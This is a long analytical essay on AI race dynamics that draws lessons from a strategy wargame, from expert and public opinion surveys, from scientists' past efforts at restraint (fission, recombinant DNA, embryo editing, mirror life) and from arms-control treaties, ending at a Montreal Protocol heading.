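Role-playing exercises trade control for realism. Since 2018, a group of mostly British and American researchers has been developing Intelligence Rising, a game in which two teams play the American and Chinese governments and two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. On each turn, which represents two years, a team takes two policy actions it invents and divides its research effort between making AI more capable and making it safer. Policy actions and research can both be secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice. The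 most advanced technology in the game is AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did, and a team that deploys it has to roll dice to find out whether it is safe.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. The companies usually raced each other, and told governments how much safety mattered while neglecting it themselves. Teams stole each other's research in almost every game. The American companies generally sided with the American government and the Chinese company with the Chinese government. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.

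Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. When one did, the facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one party with a large research programme tried to cheat. Facilitators made cheating harder if the teams had put more effort into verification. In almost all the games, the facilitator explicitly gave the team about to deploy the most advanced AI the chance to wait. No team chose to wait because of an immediate worry about safety, although many players worked on AI risks or were training to.

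The games that went better usually involved cooperation between the two governments, and often a pause well before the most advanced AI was within reach. This fits Abraham and colleagues' finding that cooperation is easier to maintain while the prize is far off. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also came to think that an agreement must guarantee that both democratic and authoritarian governments keep their independence, whichever side builds the most advanced AI first. Without that guarantee, the side that is behind may decide that an attack is its last chance to survive. The researchers admit it is hard to see what would hold the winner to such a promise.

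The players' choices are more informative than the endings. The facilitators designed the game partly to raise awareness of catastrophic AI risks. They decided how dangerous a race would be and which actions worked, so a good ending after a pause mostly reflects their own beliefs. They wrote the study from memory, with the help of reports covering only 17 of the 43 games, and they give few exact counts. Most players were Westerners guessing how Chinese leaders would behave. A team that deployed dangerous AI on the last turn lost only a game, which may explain some of the recklessness. Even so, it is discouraging that people who knew the dangers so rarely stopped near the end.

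### How many people believe in the danger

In all these exercises, somebody told the players how large the risk was. With superintelligence, people have to judge it for themselves, and they disagree. The largest survey of experts is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which Katja Grace and colleagues ran in late 2023 and published in 2025. They invited researchers who had published in any of six leading AI journals and conferences, and about 15 per cent (2,778 people) replied.

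They asked researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5 per cent. When they asked about such an outcome happening because people couldn't control advanced AI, the median was 10 per cent, even though this is only one way the first outcome could happen. The inconsistency suggests that many researchers didn't have a firm estimate in mind. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent gave a probability of at least 10 per cent. Differences of a few percentage points could matter, as they did in the invented example of A and B, where the less worried side could start the race.

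The researchers did not agree about slowing down either. About 35 per cent said they would be most optimistic about humanity's future if AI progress over the next five years were slower than it is now, while 27 per cent chose the current speed and 38 per cent a faster one. According to Rendall and colleagues, more than half the participants thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. A government that believed this would have a reason to race, because it might fear being without the technology even if it also feared building it.

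These answers are now three years old. The researchers gave AI a 50 per cent chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, whereas Rendall and colleagues report that many people now expect this within a decade. Opinions about the danger have probably changed too. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* show that concern is common inside the leading companies, but they are not a random sample.

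The American public is more cautious than the researchers were. In the autumn of 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, polled 2,000 American adults. It found that 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed, while only 5 per cent wanted it developed as fast as possible. "Until it is proven safe" is an easy condition to agree with, because it requires no sacrifice from the respondent and doesn't mention competition with China.

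In the spring of 2025, Gallup asked about 3,000 American adults a more balanced question. Eighty per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. But about four in five also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Many people evidently want both, and neither answer shows which they would give up if they had to choose. If a politician proposed a pause, the 80 per cent might shrink quickly once opponents described it as letting China win.

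Less is known about opinion in China. When the polling company Ipsos surveyed 32 countries in 2024, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. This suggests that a Chinese government would face less public pressure to slow AI down, but the question was about everyday products, and a person can like a translation app and still oppose building a superintelligence. Ipsos's Chinese respondents, who are questioned online, are also more urban and better educated than the population as a whole. Public opinion has less influence on government decisions about AI in China than in the United States, and no pollster has asked China's leaders what chance of catastrophe they would accept.

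## Scientists who tried to hold back their own fields

Scientists usually see the dangers of their field long before politicians or the public do, and nobody can build the technology without them. Collective restraint should therefore be easier among scientists than in other groups. Physicists tried it with nuclear fission in 1939. Biologists have since tried it with recombinant DNA, heritable changes to human genes, and most recently mirror bacteria.

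### Nuclear fission and the secrecy plan

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had come to Britain to escape the Nazis, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If a particle that struck a nucleus freed two more, those could strike two more nuclei, and so on, releasing enormous energy. In 1935 he suggested that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with each other. Britain's leading physicists were unenthusiastic, as Weart (1976) recounts in *Scientists with a secret*. They thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the versions he had in mind then. They also felt that secrecy was contrary to science.

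In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, learned that a uranium nucleus splits when a neutron hits it. If each split released enough new neutrons to cause a chain reaction, a bomb might be possible. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the subject secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10 per cent and called that remote. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote if "we may die of it".

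At first, very few people had to agree to delay publication. According to Weart, only two groups were running the experiment that could detect the new neutrons, one at Columbia and one in Paris under Frédéric Joliot-Curie. Both found them by the middle of March. The Paris group published its results. The Columbia physicists sent theirs to a journal but asked it to delay printing, because Fermi had agreed to accept the majority's wishes.

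No one had yet published the crucial number, how many neutrons each split releases. At the end of March Szilard and his friends cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would send their papers to journals to establish who was first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and a rival group in Washington agreed to hold back its results. Niels Bohr went along, although he doubted the plan would work.

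Joliot-Curie refused. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American history, attributes his refusal to a single earlier publication, but Weart found several reasons. Joliot-Curie believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years off. His group hoped to develop nuclear power and might lose funding if someone else published first. They found it hard to believe that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact, especially one that seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Szilard had written in February that he would cable if the Americans agreed on anything, and when weeks passed without a cable, the French assumed he had dropped the idea. Fermi had also written, but without mentioning secrecy. The French had probably also seen a press release wrongly stating that the Washington group had already announced the same discovery.

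Some of these reasons would have applied even if every other laboratory had kept quiet. But several were doubts about what the other laboratories would do, and a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have removed them. Columbia also gave up partly by mistake. Rabi found that a physicist in Illinois knew the results and concluded that they had leaked, but Szilard had told the physicist in confidence.

On 22 April the French published their estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Germany wrote to the education ministry and the war office about uranium, and a British physicist warned his government. The publication may have prompted Soviet physicists to do the same. Weart thinks Szilard's plan came "within an inch of success". Even if it had succeeded, it would probably only have caused a delay, since German chemists had discovered fission and,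 according to *Nuclear Fission* (1986), it was common knowledge in 1939 that a bomb had come closer.

Szilard kept trying, and in early 1940 he withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor. Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, then found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite, a cheap form of carbon, could slow neutrons in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish, but the head of the Columbia group persuaded him to keep the measurement secret. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption wrongly, gave up on carbon, and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publication "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war. The claim can't be much stronger than that, since a country with a reactor is still far from having a bomb.

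In June 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist newly elected to the National Academy of Sciences, wrote to journal editors asking them to send any paper on fission to his committee before printing it. He expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks he had stopped all sensitive American publications on fission, without any help from the government. Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed partly because he went to a few editors instead of many scientists, and partly because the German army was overrunning France. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from American journals, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb.

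Breit's censorship kept knowledge from an enemy, but it was not restraint, because the physicists who kept quiet soon helped build the weapon.

### Racing a rival that had stopped

Szilard himself had changed course by then. In the summer of 1939 he drafted the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about uranium, and he then pressed for faster American work. His attempt to use secrecy to keep Germany from building a bomb had failed, so he wanted the United States to have one first.

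His fear was reasonable. Germany had excellent physicists, a government uranium project, and access to uranium from occupied countries. But early in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war and handed the project to civilian scientists. They continued with modest research and never got a reactor to work. That year the United States began building its bomb on an industrial scale. The Americans didn't find convincing evidence of how little the Germans had done until November 1944, when an intelligence team captured a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg.

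For more than two years, then, the United States was racing a rival that had dropped out. A government can be quite wrong about a rival's programme for years, and secrecy on both sides prolongs the mistake. The United States still had reason to go ahead in 1942, because if it had underestimated Germany instead, Hitler might have had the only bomb. Neither government could have proposed an inspection in the middle of a war. Rivals at peace have more ways to find out what the other is doing, and more reason to use them before they commit themselves.

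Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter a German one. When he learned in late 1944 that the Germans had given up on building one, he left. He is the only scientist known to have left the project for that reason, and the work continued without him. Officials suspected him of spying, and he had to promise not to tell his colleagues why he was going, so his example had little chance to influence them. He later recalled that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had said at a dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union.

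Other scientists stayed and objected. In June 1945 a committee of seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by James Franck and including Szilard, sent the government the Franck Report. They argued that the United States could not prevent an arms race by keeping its knowledge secret or buying up uranium, and that other countries might overcome its lead in three or four years. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years later. The committee also warned that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for international control, which the United States proposed in the Baruch Plan of 1946. They wanted the bomb demonstrated in a desert or on a barren island before any attack. Four senior physicists, including Fermi, advised the government that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. In July Szilard collected 70 signatures on a petition, but President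 Truman did not see it before the bombs fell.

In 1939 two laboratories could have kept the crucial measurement secret. By 1945 thousands of people understood the danger, but a few officials made the decision. Scientists have the most control over a technology before governments start funding it, which is also when the danger is easiest to dismiss.

### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium related to those in the human gut. He postponed the experiment when colleagues pointed out that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer.

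In July 1974 Berg and ten others, including most of the leaders of the field, published a letter in which they asked biologists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The request covered only part of the field, and Berg's group also called for an international meeting to decide what to do next. Some biologists grumbled, but as far as anyone knows, everyone complied.

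About 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and ended the moratorium after some seven months. They replaced it with precautions that were stricter for experiments with higher estimated risk, including the use of weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. They still ruled out a few experiments. In 1976 the American government turned the recommendations into rules for the research it funded, and it relaxed them over the following years as no accidents came to light.

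James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to think it was a mistake. Zadeh writes in *The Doomsday Organism* that Watson complained that biologists were putting off research because of dangers nobody could quantify, and later said he would rather eat the altered bacteria than be licked by a neighbour's dog. The good safety record since then supports him to some extent, though it may be partly due to the precautions.

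The pause was easy to keep because it was short, it had a clear end, and only a few laboratories, most of them dependent on public money, had the skill to break it. There was almost no biotechnology industry yet. The biologists' agreement also did not stop secret work. Soviet scientists attended Asilomar while their government was setting up a secret programme to make germ weapons, partly by genetic engineering.

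### Editing genes that children inherit

Far more people can edit the genes of a human embryo. CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, made the work cheap from about 2012, and any fertility clinic with a competent molecular biologist could attempt it. In December 2015 the American, British and Chinese science academies held a summit in Washington for scientists from many countries. The organisers said in a statement that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the method was safe and society broadly agreed to it. They did not propose a ban, and they allowed research on embryos to continue.

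In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third edited child was born later. Several American scientists had known of his plans, and some had objected, but none had warned the public. Zadeh reports that He Jiankui expected a Nobel Prize. Instead, researchers around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and gave two colleagues lighter sentences. Chinese guidelines already forbade what he did but carried no criminal penalty. China has since made it a specific crime.

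The births also hardened opinion elsewhere. In March 2019 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called for a global moratorium until there was an international framework. Yeager reports in *Scientists Push for a Moratorium on Human Germline Editing* that the Royal Society, two American national academies and the US National Institutes of Health supported the call. No such framework exists, but more than 70 countries prohibit the practice and none expressly permits it. The US Congress has stopped the drug regulator from considering any trial. He Jiankui is free again and still thinks of himself as a pioneer. In 2025 American investors began to fund companies that hope to make embryo editing safe enough to sell, so the commercial pressure is probably greater now than in 2018.

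As far as anyone knows, nobody has repeated the experiment, which is a fairly good record for a technique that so many people could use. But prospective parents give up little by waiting for the technique, since most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos screened instead.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in a left-handed and a right-handed form. All known life uses right-handed DNA and builds its proteins from left-handed components. A mirror bacterium would be made from the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to detect it, and the viruses and other predators that keep bacteria in check might be unable to destroy it.

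Biologists wanted to build mirror cells. John Glass, of the J. Craig Venter Institute, recalls that none of the 80 or 90 specialists at a 2018 US National Science Foundation workshop thought this a bad idea, according to DeMarco in *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*. The following year, a team that included the biochemist Kate Adamala won grants of about $4 million to work towards making them. The first doubts came partly from outside the field. Ornes reports in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that someone in the biosecurity group at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, suggested examining the risk. In 2019 the foundation began to fund a biologist to do so, among other work. Adamala changed her mind only gradually, by about 2024.

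In December 2024, 38 scientists, including Adamala and Glass, published a warning in the journal *Science* with a 299-page technical report. They argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria, even with built-in safeguards, without compelling evidence that the bacteria would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They wrote that research aimed at creating mirror bacteria should "not be permitted" and that funders should say they won't support it (quoted in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). They recommended that work continue on mirror molecules, which can't reproduce and may make long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. By April 2025, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed a call for rules to prevent mirror life.

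The most substantial refusal came from Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist in China who has spent about ten years trying to make a mirror-image version of the ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins in a cell. In *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?*, Zhu (2025) accepts that nobody should create dangerous organisms, but objects to restricting basic research decades ahead of a hypothetical threat. His group needed nearly four years to make a single mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, and a bacterium needs hundreds or thousands of different components. He proposes waiting to pass laws until somebody assembles an ordinary living cell from its parts, because a mirror cell would be much harder to make and there would still be time.

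Glass thinks that a mirror ribosome would itself bring mirror life much closer. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) reject the general approach of tightening rules as knowledge grows, because there are few reliable warning signs and, by the first success, it might already be too late to contain mirror life. Zhu's checkpoint is at least visible, if whoever reaches it publishes. But his plan depends on the step from an ordinary cell to a mirror cell taking longer than governments need to pass laws, and nobody knows how long that step would take.

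Others doubt the danger itself. Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas, told Zadeh that a mirror organism would starve or lose out to natural organisms because it could not use most of the food around it. The scientists who issued the warning answer that some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no handedness and would be enough to live on. A direct test would mean making the organism, so the dispute may have to be settled without one. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) reports a survey of professionals who would conduct or oversee such research. About 27 per cent favoured prohibiting attempts to create mirror organisms now, 31 per cent were against and 42 per cent were unsure, although 80 per cent wanted governments to start considering the matter.

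Institutions have acted faster than opinion has changed. Several American funders have said they won't pay for attempts to create mirror life, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, and the scientists who issued the warning believe that nobody is now making one. UNESCO has recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, in *Mirror Life*, called for clear "red lines" and warned that further progress could lower the cost and so enable more people to try. An international group is drafting policy recommendations. Its four chairs include the president of the European Research Council and the head of a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*.

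The firmest step so far came in July 2026, when the United States Government's *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibited federal funding for creating mirror organisms at home or abroad. Researchers who fail to recognise and report forbidden work can lose federal money for up to five years. Privately funded work remains legal, and stopping it would take a new law, but institutions that receive federal money must report such work every year.

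Kalra and colleagues, at the Rand Corporation, go further and argue that the United States should commit to never developing mirror life, even if it suspects that others are doing so. Szilard drew the opposite conclusion about Germany. Kalra's position makes sense because a mirror bacterium would endanger its maker as much as anyone else, so having one would be no defence. She and her colleagues therefore recommend openness, and early cooperation with China in particular, because secrecy could start a race that no country has reason to enter. They also recognise that somebody might reject the warnings or imagine that mirror life could be a controllable weapon.

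### Does restraint last only when waiting is cheap?

The entries below on laboratories and agreement are rough judgements.

| | Laboratories able to go ahead | What they stood to gain | Agreement on the danger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Two at first, soon many | Nuclear power, a decisive weapon | Weak: most thought a bomb remote | Secrecy plan failed |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Dozens at most | Discoveries, later an industry | Strong enough for a short pause | Pause held, then rules |
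| Embryo editing, 2015 | Hundreds or more | Fame, some profit | Strong on safety, weaker on principle | One known breach |
| Mirror life, 2024 | None yet | Prestige, cheaper drugs | Broad among experts, with dissent | No known attempt |

These results depend partly on what a single breach does, and not only on the number of laboratories. The secrecy plan failed with two laboratories, while restraint over embryo editing has survived with hundreds. Once Joliot-Curie published, there was nothing left to conceal. He Jiankui's experiment wronged three children and their parents but endangered nobody else, and other scientists could go on refraining. An escaped mirror bacterium would be more like the French paper, because nobody could take it back.

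The last column may suggest a gloomier explanation, that moratoria last only where little is lost by waiting. The biologists who paused in 1974 lost seven months. Parents can have embryos screened instead of edited, and mirror life is at least a decade away, so researchers lose almost nothing this year by giving it up. Restraint collapsed where the prize was large and immediate, as with fission. Homeland Security News Wire credits Asilomar with keeping research from running ahead of safety, but doubts that firms would be as patient. Even when scientists agree to a pause, some can keep working. The security scholar Filippa Lentzos told Zadeh that when the US National Institutes of Health lifted a three-year ban on risky virus experiments in 2017, a batch of papers appeared at once, as if the work had never stopped.

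People can reduce what scientists lose by waiting. "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" left useful mirror molecules out of its proposed ban, and the biologists of 1974 asked for a halt to two kinds of experiment instead of a whole technique. Breit offered physicists later credit for papers they withheld. Szilard suggested extra pay for young physicists, for whom not publishing was a sacrifice. The loss also depends on what people believe. Researchers had funding to pursue mirror cells, but once they decided that success might kill everyone, they no longer saw much to lose by stopping.

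This reply works best when the technology also endangers whoever builds it. It would not have helped much in 1939, because a country could hope to drop an atomic bomb on another country. None of these cases shows scientists holding back for long when a large reward was within reach.

These four famous cases show that scientists sometimes stop, since biologists kept the 1974 moratorium and Adamala's colleagues gave up a goal they had grants to pursue. But they don't show how often such attempts succeed, because people remember the dramatic ones, and a line of research that somebody quietly dropped leaves little trace. The cases also aren't independent, since Berg, who led the 1974 letter, signed the 2019 call for a moratorium on embryo editing. Profits, military value and agreement on the danger all varied together, so nobody can tell from these cases which mattered most. Mirror life might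 eventually help separate these factors, but so far its researchers have held back for two years from something that none of them could yet have made.

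## What treaties on dangerous technologies have achieved

Scientists who agree not to work on a technology can't stop a government from hiring others who will. It takes a treaty to bind governments, and since 1945 they have negotiated over nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and over the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The results range from complete failure to almost complete success.

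### The Baruch Plan

In the summer of 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it had about nine. An American committee had proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. This would have made verification simpler, because inspectors could have treated any enrichment plant outside the authority's control as a violation. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations in June, added that no great power should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

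The Soviet Union, which was secretly building a bomb, wanted the reverse order, with countries destroying their weapons first and settling the controls afterwards. In December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan also needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and it was never adopted. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

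*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews work by scholars who blame the plan's failure on growing hostility between the United States and the Soviet Union, secrecy, American domestic politics and fears for national sovereignty. Some put most weight on the Soviet belief that the plan would make American dominance permanent. That belief was reasonable, because the Soviet Union would have had to stop its own work and admit inspectors while the United States still had bombs, and the Americans would have known how to make more even after destroying them. But Stalin might well have refused a fairer timetable too. The failure is therefore good evidence that a country close to getting a decisive weapon is hard to stop by agreement, but it shows little about whether international ownership would have worked.

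### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

By the mid-1960s five countries had tested nuclear weapons. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, had named eight that might soon build them: West Germany, China, India, Japan, Australia, South Africa, Sweden and Israel. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that both superpowers came to fear this spread because it would weaken their dominance as well as make war more likely. The Soviet Union particularly feared a West German bomb. In 1966, with China testing and India apparently moving towards a weapon, the two sides compromised. The Americans let lapse a plan for a jointly crewed NATO nuclear fleet, and the Soviets stopped asking for treaty wording that would have banned NATO allies from training with American nuclear weapons.

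The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. The five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 may keep their weapons but must not help others get them. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. In return they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to pursue disarmament.

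Cameron thinks this exchange, often called a grand bargain, mattered less than people suppose. Members could still trade civil nuclear technology with countries outside the treaty, and the United States was wary of giving members extra help. The disarmament clause requires members only to pursue negotiations, not to finish them. Many countries joined mainly because they would be safer if their neighbours had no bomb, and American promises to defend allies gave those allies less reason to build their own. For such countries the choice resembled an assurance game, and the treaty gave them some assurance that their neighbours would also go without the bomb.

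Under both the Baruch Plan and the NPT, countries without the bomb were to go without it while others still had it. Unlike the Baruch Plan, the NPT had the support of both superpowers in 1968, and they had to give up very little under it.

About 190 countries now belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and nine countries in the world have nuclear weapons. Of the eight countries McNamara listed as potential nuclear powers, four built the weapons (China, India, Israel and South Africa), and South Africa later dismantled its own. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. McNamara's list was only a guess, so estimating how many countries would have built the bomb without the treaty requires statistical analysis.

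The IAEA's board has found six members in breach of their inspection agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Inspectors at first looked mainly at material a country had declared, so Iraq could run a secret programme until it lost a war in 1991. The consequences of a breach depended more on the violator's position than on the treaty. The UN disarmed Iraq after its defeat, Libya agreed in December 2003 to give up its programme while seeking better relations with the West, and North Korea has kept its nuclear weapons despite being under sanctions since 2006.

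In May 2026 the conference that reviews the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) every few years ended without an agreed document for the third time running. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on a sentence stating that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused and objected that the drafters had removed a passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The drafters had also removed text expressing concern about North Korea's programme and calling for new American–Russian talks, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a single regional dispute for the deadlock, as one had caused those in 2015 and 2022.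 But the conference's president, Do Hung Viet, told reporters that members disagreed about other passages too.

Viet called the outcome "disastrous for this regime". That may be too gloomy, because the conferences of 1980, 1990 and 2005 also failed, and members' obligations don't depend on the conferences. Iran is probably a more serious threat to the treaty. In September the IAEA's board voted to refer Iran to the Security Council, with 23 members in favour and Russia, China and Niger against, according to Al-Ahed News' *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal*. Iranian lawmakers have since submitted a bill to leave the treaty. The head of parliament's security committee said on 23 November that parliament would urgently pass such a law if the country's leaders decided on it, but they had not done so, according to Vesti.bg's *Иранският парламент е готов спешно да приеме закон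 за излизане от ДНЯО* (2026). Iran still officially says it does not want nuclear weapons.

An Iranian lawmaker complained that membership in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) had not protected Iran from attack by nuclear powers, according to Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*. Other governments may notice that the United States has bombed Iran, a member, but not North Korea, which left and built a bomb. That comparison could persuade a frightened government to leave, though it isn't entirely fair, since Iran had enriched uranium far beyond what its power stations needed and North Korea could shell Seoul long before it had a bomb.

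### New START and the end of limits

The NPT sets no ceiling on the arsenals of the five recognised nuclear states. The United States and Russia limited theirs through a series of treaties that began with SALT I, and over the years their arsenals fell from peaks of more than 30,000 warheads each. The last of these treaties, New START, signed in 2010, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Edelman (2021) points out in *Arms Control*, written for the American think tank CSBA, that the real number of deployed warheads could be higher, because each bomber counted as one warhead however many it carried.

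Inspections under the New START treaty stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation but promised to respect the treaty's limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two countries had already used. It expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without agreed limits for the first time in more than fifty years.

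Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump did not take up the offer and wanted a new treaty that included China. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) quotes an American official saying that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026". Russia replied that Britain and France should then join too. The day after the expiry, the Kremlin said both sides saw the need for quick talks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). In late September, its spokesman was still complaining that the talks should have begun "yesterday", as DeCamp (2026) reports in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*.

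On 19 November, Trump, Putin and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen. According to Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, they agreed to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, and Xi proposed a way for the three to communicate in a crisis, but they announced no limits. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. China says those two should make deep cuts before asking it to accept a ceiling. A treaty that froze all three arsenals at their current size would keep China behind, which is the kind of disadvantage the Soviet Union objected to in the Baruch Plan. A treaty that let China catch up would struggle to win support in Washington.

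### The Biological Weapons Convention

President Nixon ended America's germ weapons programme in 1969. His advisers thought that such weapons were slow, unpredictable and of little use to a country with nuclear weapons, and that poorer enemies might copy them. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. It bans developing, making or storing germs and toxins except for peaceful purposes, which include research into vaccines and other protection. Any country with good microbiologists could break it. The convention has no inspectors, and a member that suspects another can only complain to the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto an investigation.

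The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its own biological weapons programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly made drugs and vaccines. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but couldn't prove it. In 1989 the director of a Biopreparat institute defected to Britain. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation in 1992, but nobody was punished. Russia agreed to let British and American teams visit some sites, but it never opened its military laboratories.

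Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. If Soviet leaders really believed this, inspections in both countries might have removed one of their reasons for the programme. Members negotiated over inspections from 1995, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft agreement. It argued that inspections would expose the secrets of drug companies and of its own defensive research, and would probably still fail to catch a cheat. The transparency–security trade-off is especially difficult here because the same fermenter can grow a vaccine or a weapon.

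The convention now has 189 members. The United States accuses Russia and North Korea of violating it, and Russia accuses the United States (Finke, 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). Some of these accusations may be propaganda, but the convention still has no inspectorate to check them.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

A ban on chemical weapons was easier to verify, and governments agreed to one after the Cold War ended. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans making, storing and using the weapons, and requires members to destroy any they have. Any country with a chemical industry could make chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) monitors the destruction and inspects factories that handle the most worrying chemicals. A member can also demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory at short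 notice, though none has done so.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members. Israel signed but never ratified it, and Egypt and North Korea have not signed. Eight members declared stocks totalling about 72,000 tonnes, nearly all of them Russian or American. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017 and the United States in 2023, both several years late.

But inspectors can only count what they know about. Syria joined in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a nerve gas attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, or more. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but hid other weapons and went on using poison gas. In 2021 the other members suspended its voting rights, the first time they had done this to any member. Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reports that Syria had declared 26 sites and that the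 OPCW suspects about 100 more. The hidden weapons began to appear only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of bombs and rockets with the new government's help, and in July members restored Syria's vote. In August inspectors confirmed the destruction of 42 of the bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026).

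The OPCW had doubted Syria's declaration for years, so inspections gave a warning even though they didn't find the bombs. Russia is a harder problem. The UK government's *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties* accuses it of repeated violations. The best-known cases are the poisonings of Sergei Skripal in 2018 and Alexei Navalny in 2020 with a nerve agent that Soviet chemists had developed. Russia denies responsibility for both. Western governments imposed sanctions and expelled diplomats, and Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's executive council in 2023, but none of this made it admit what it had kept.

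### The Montreal Protocol

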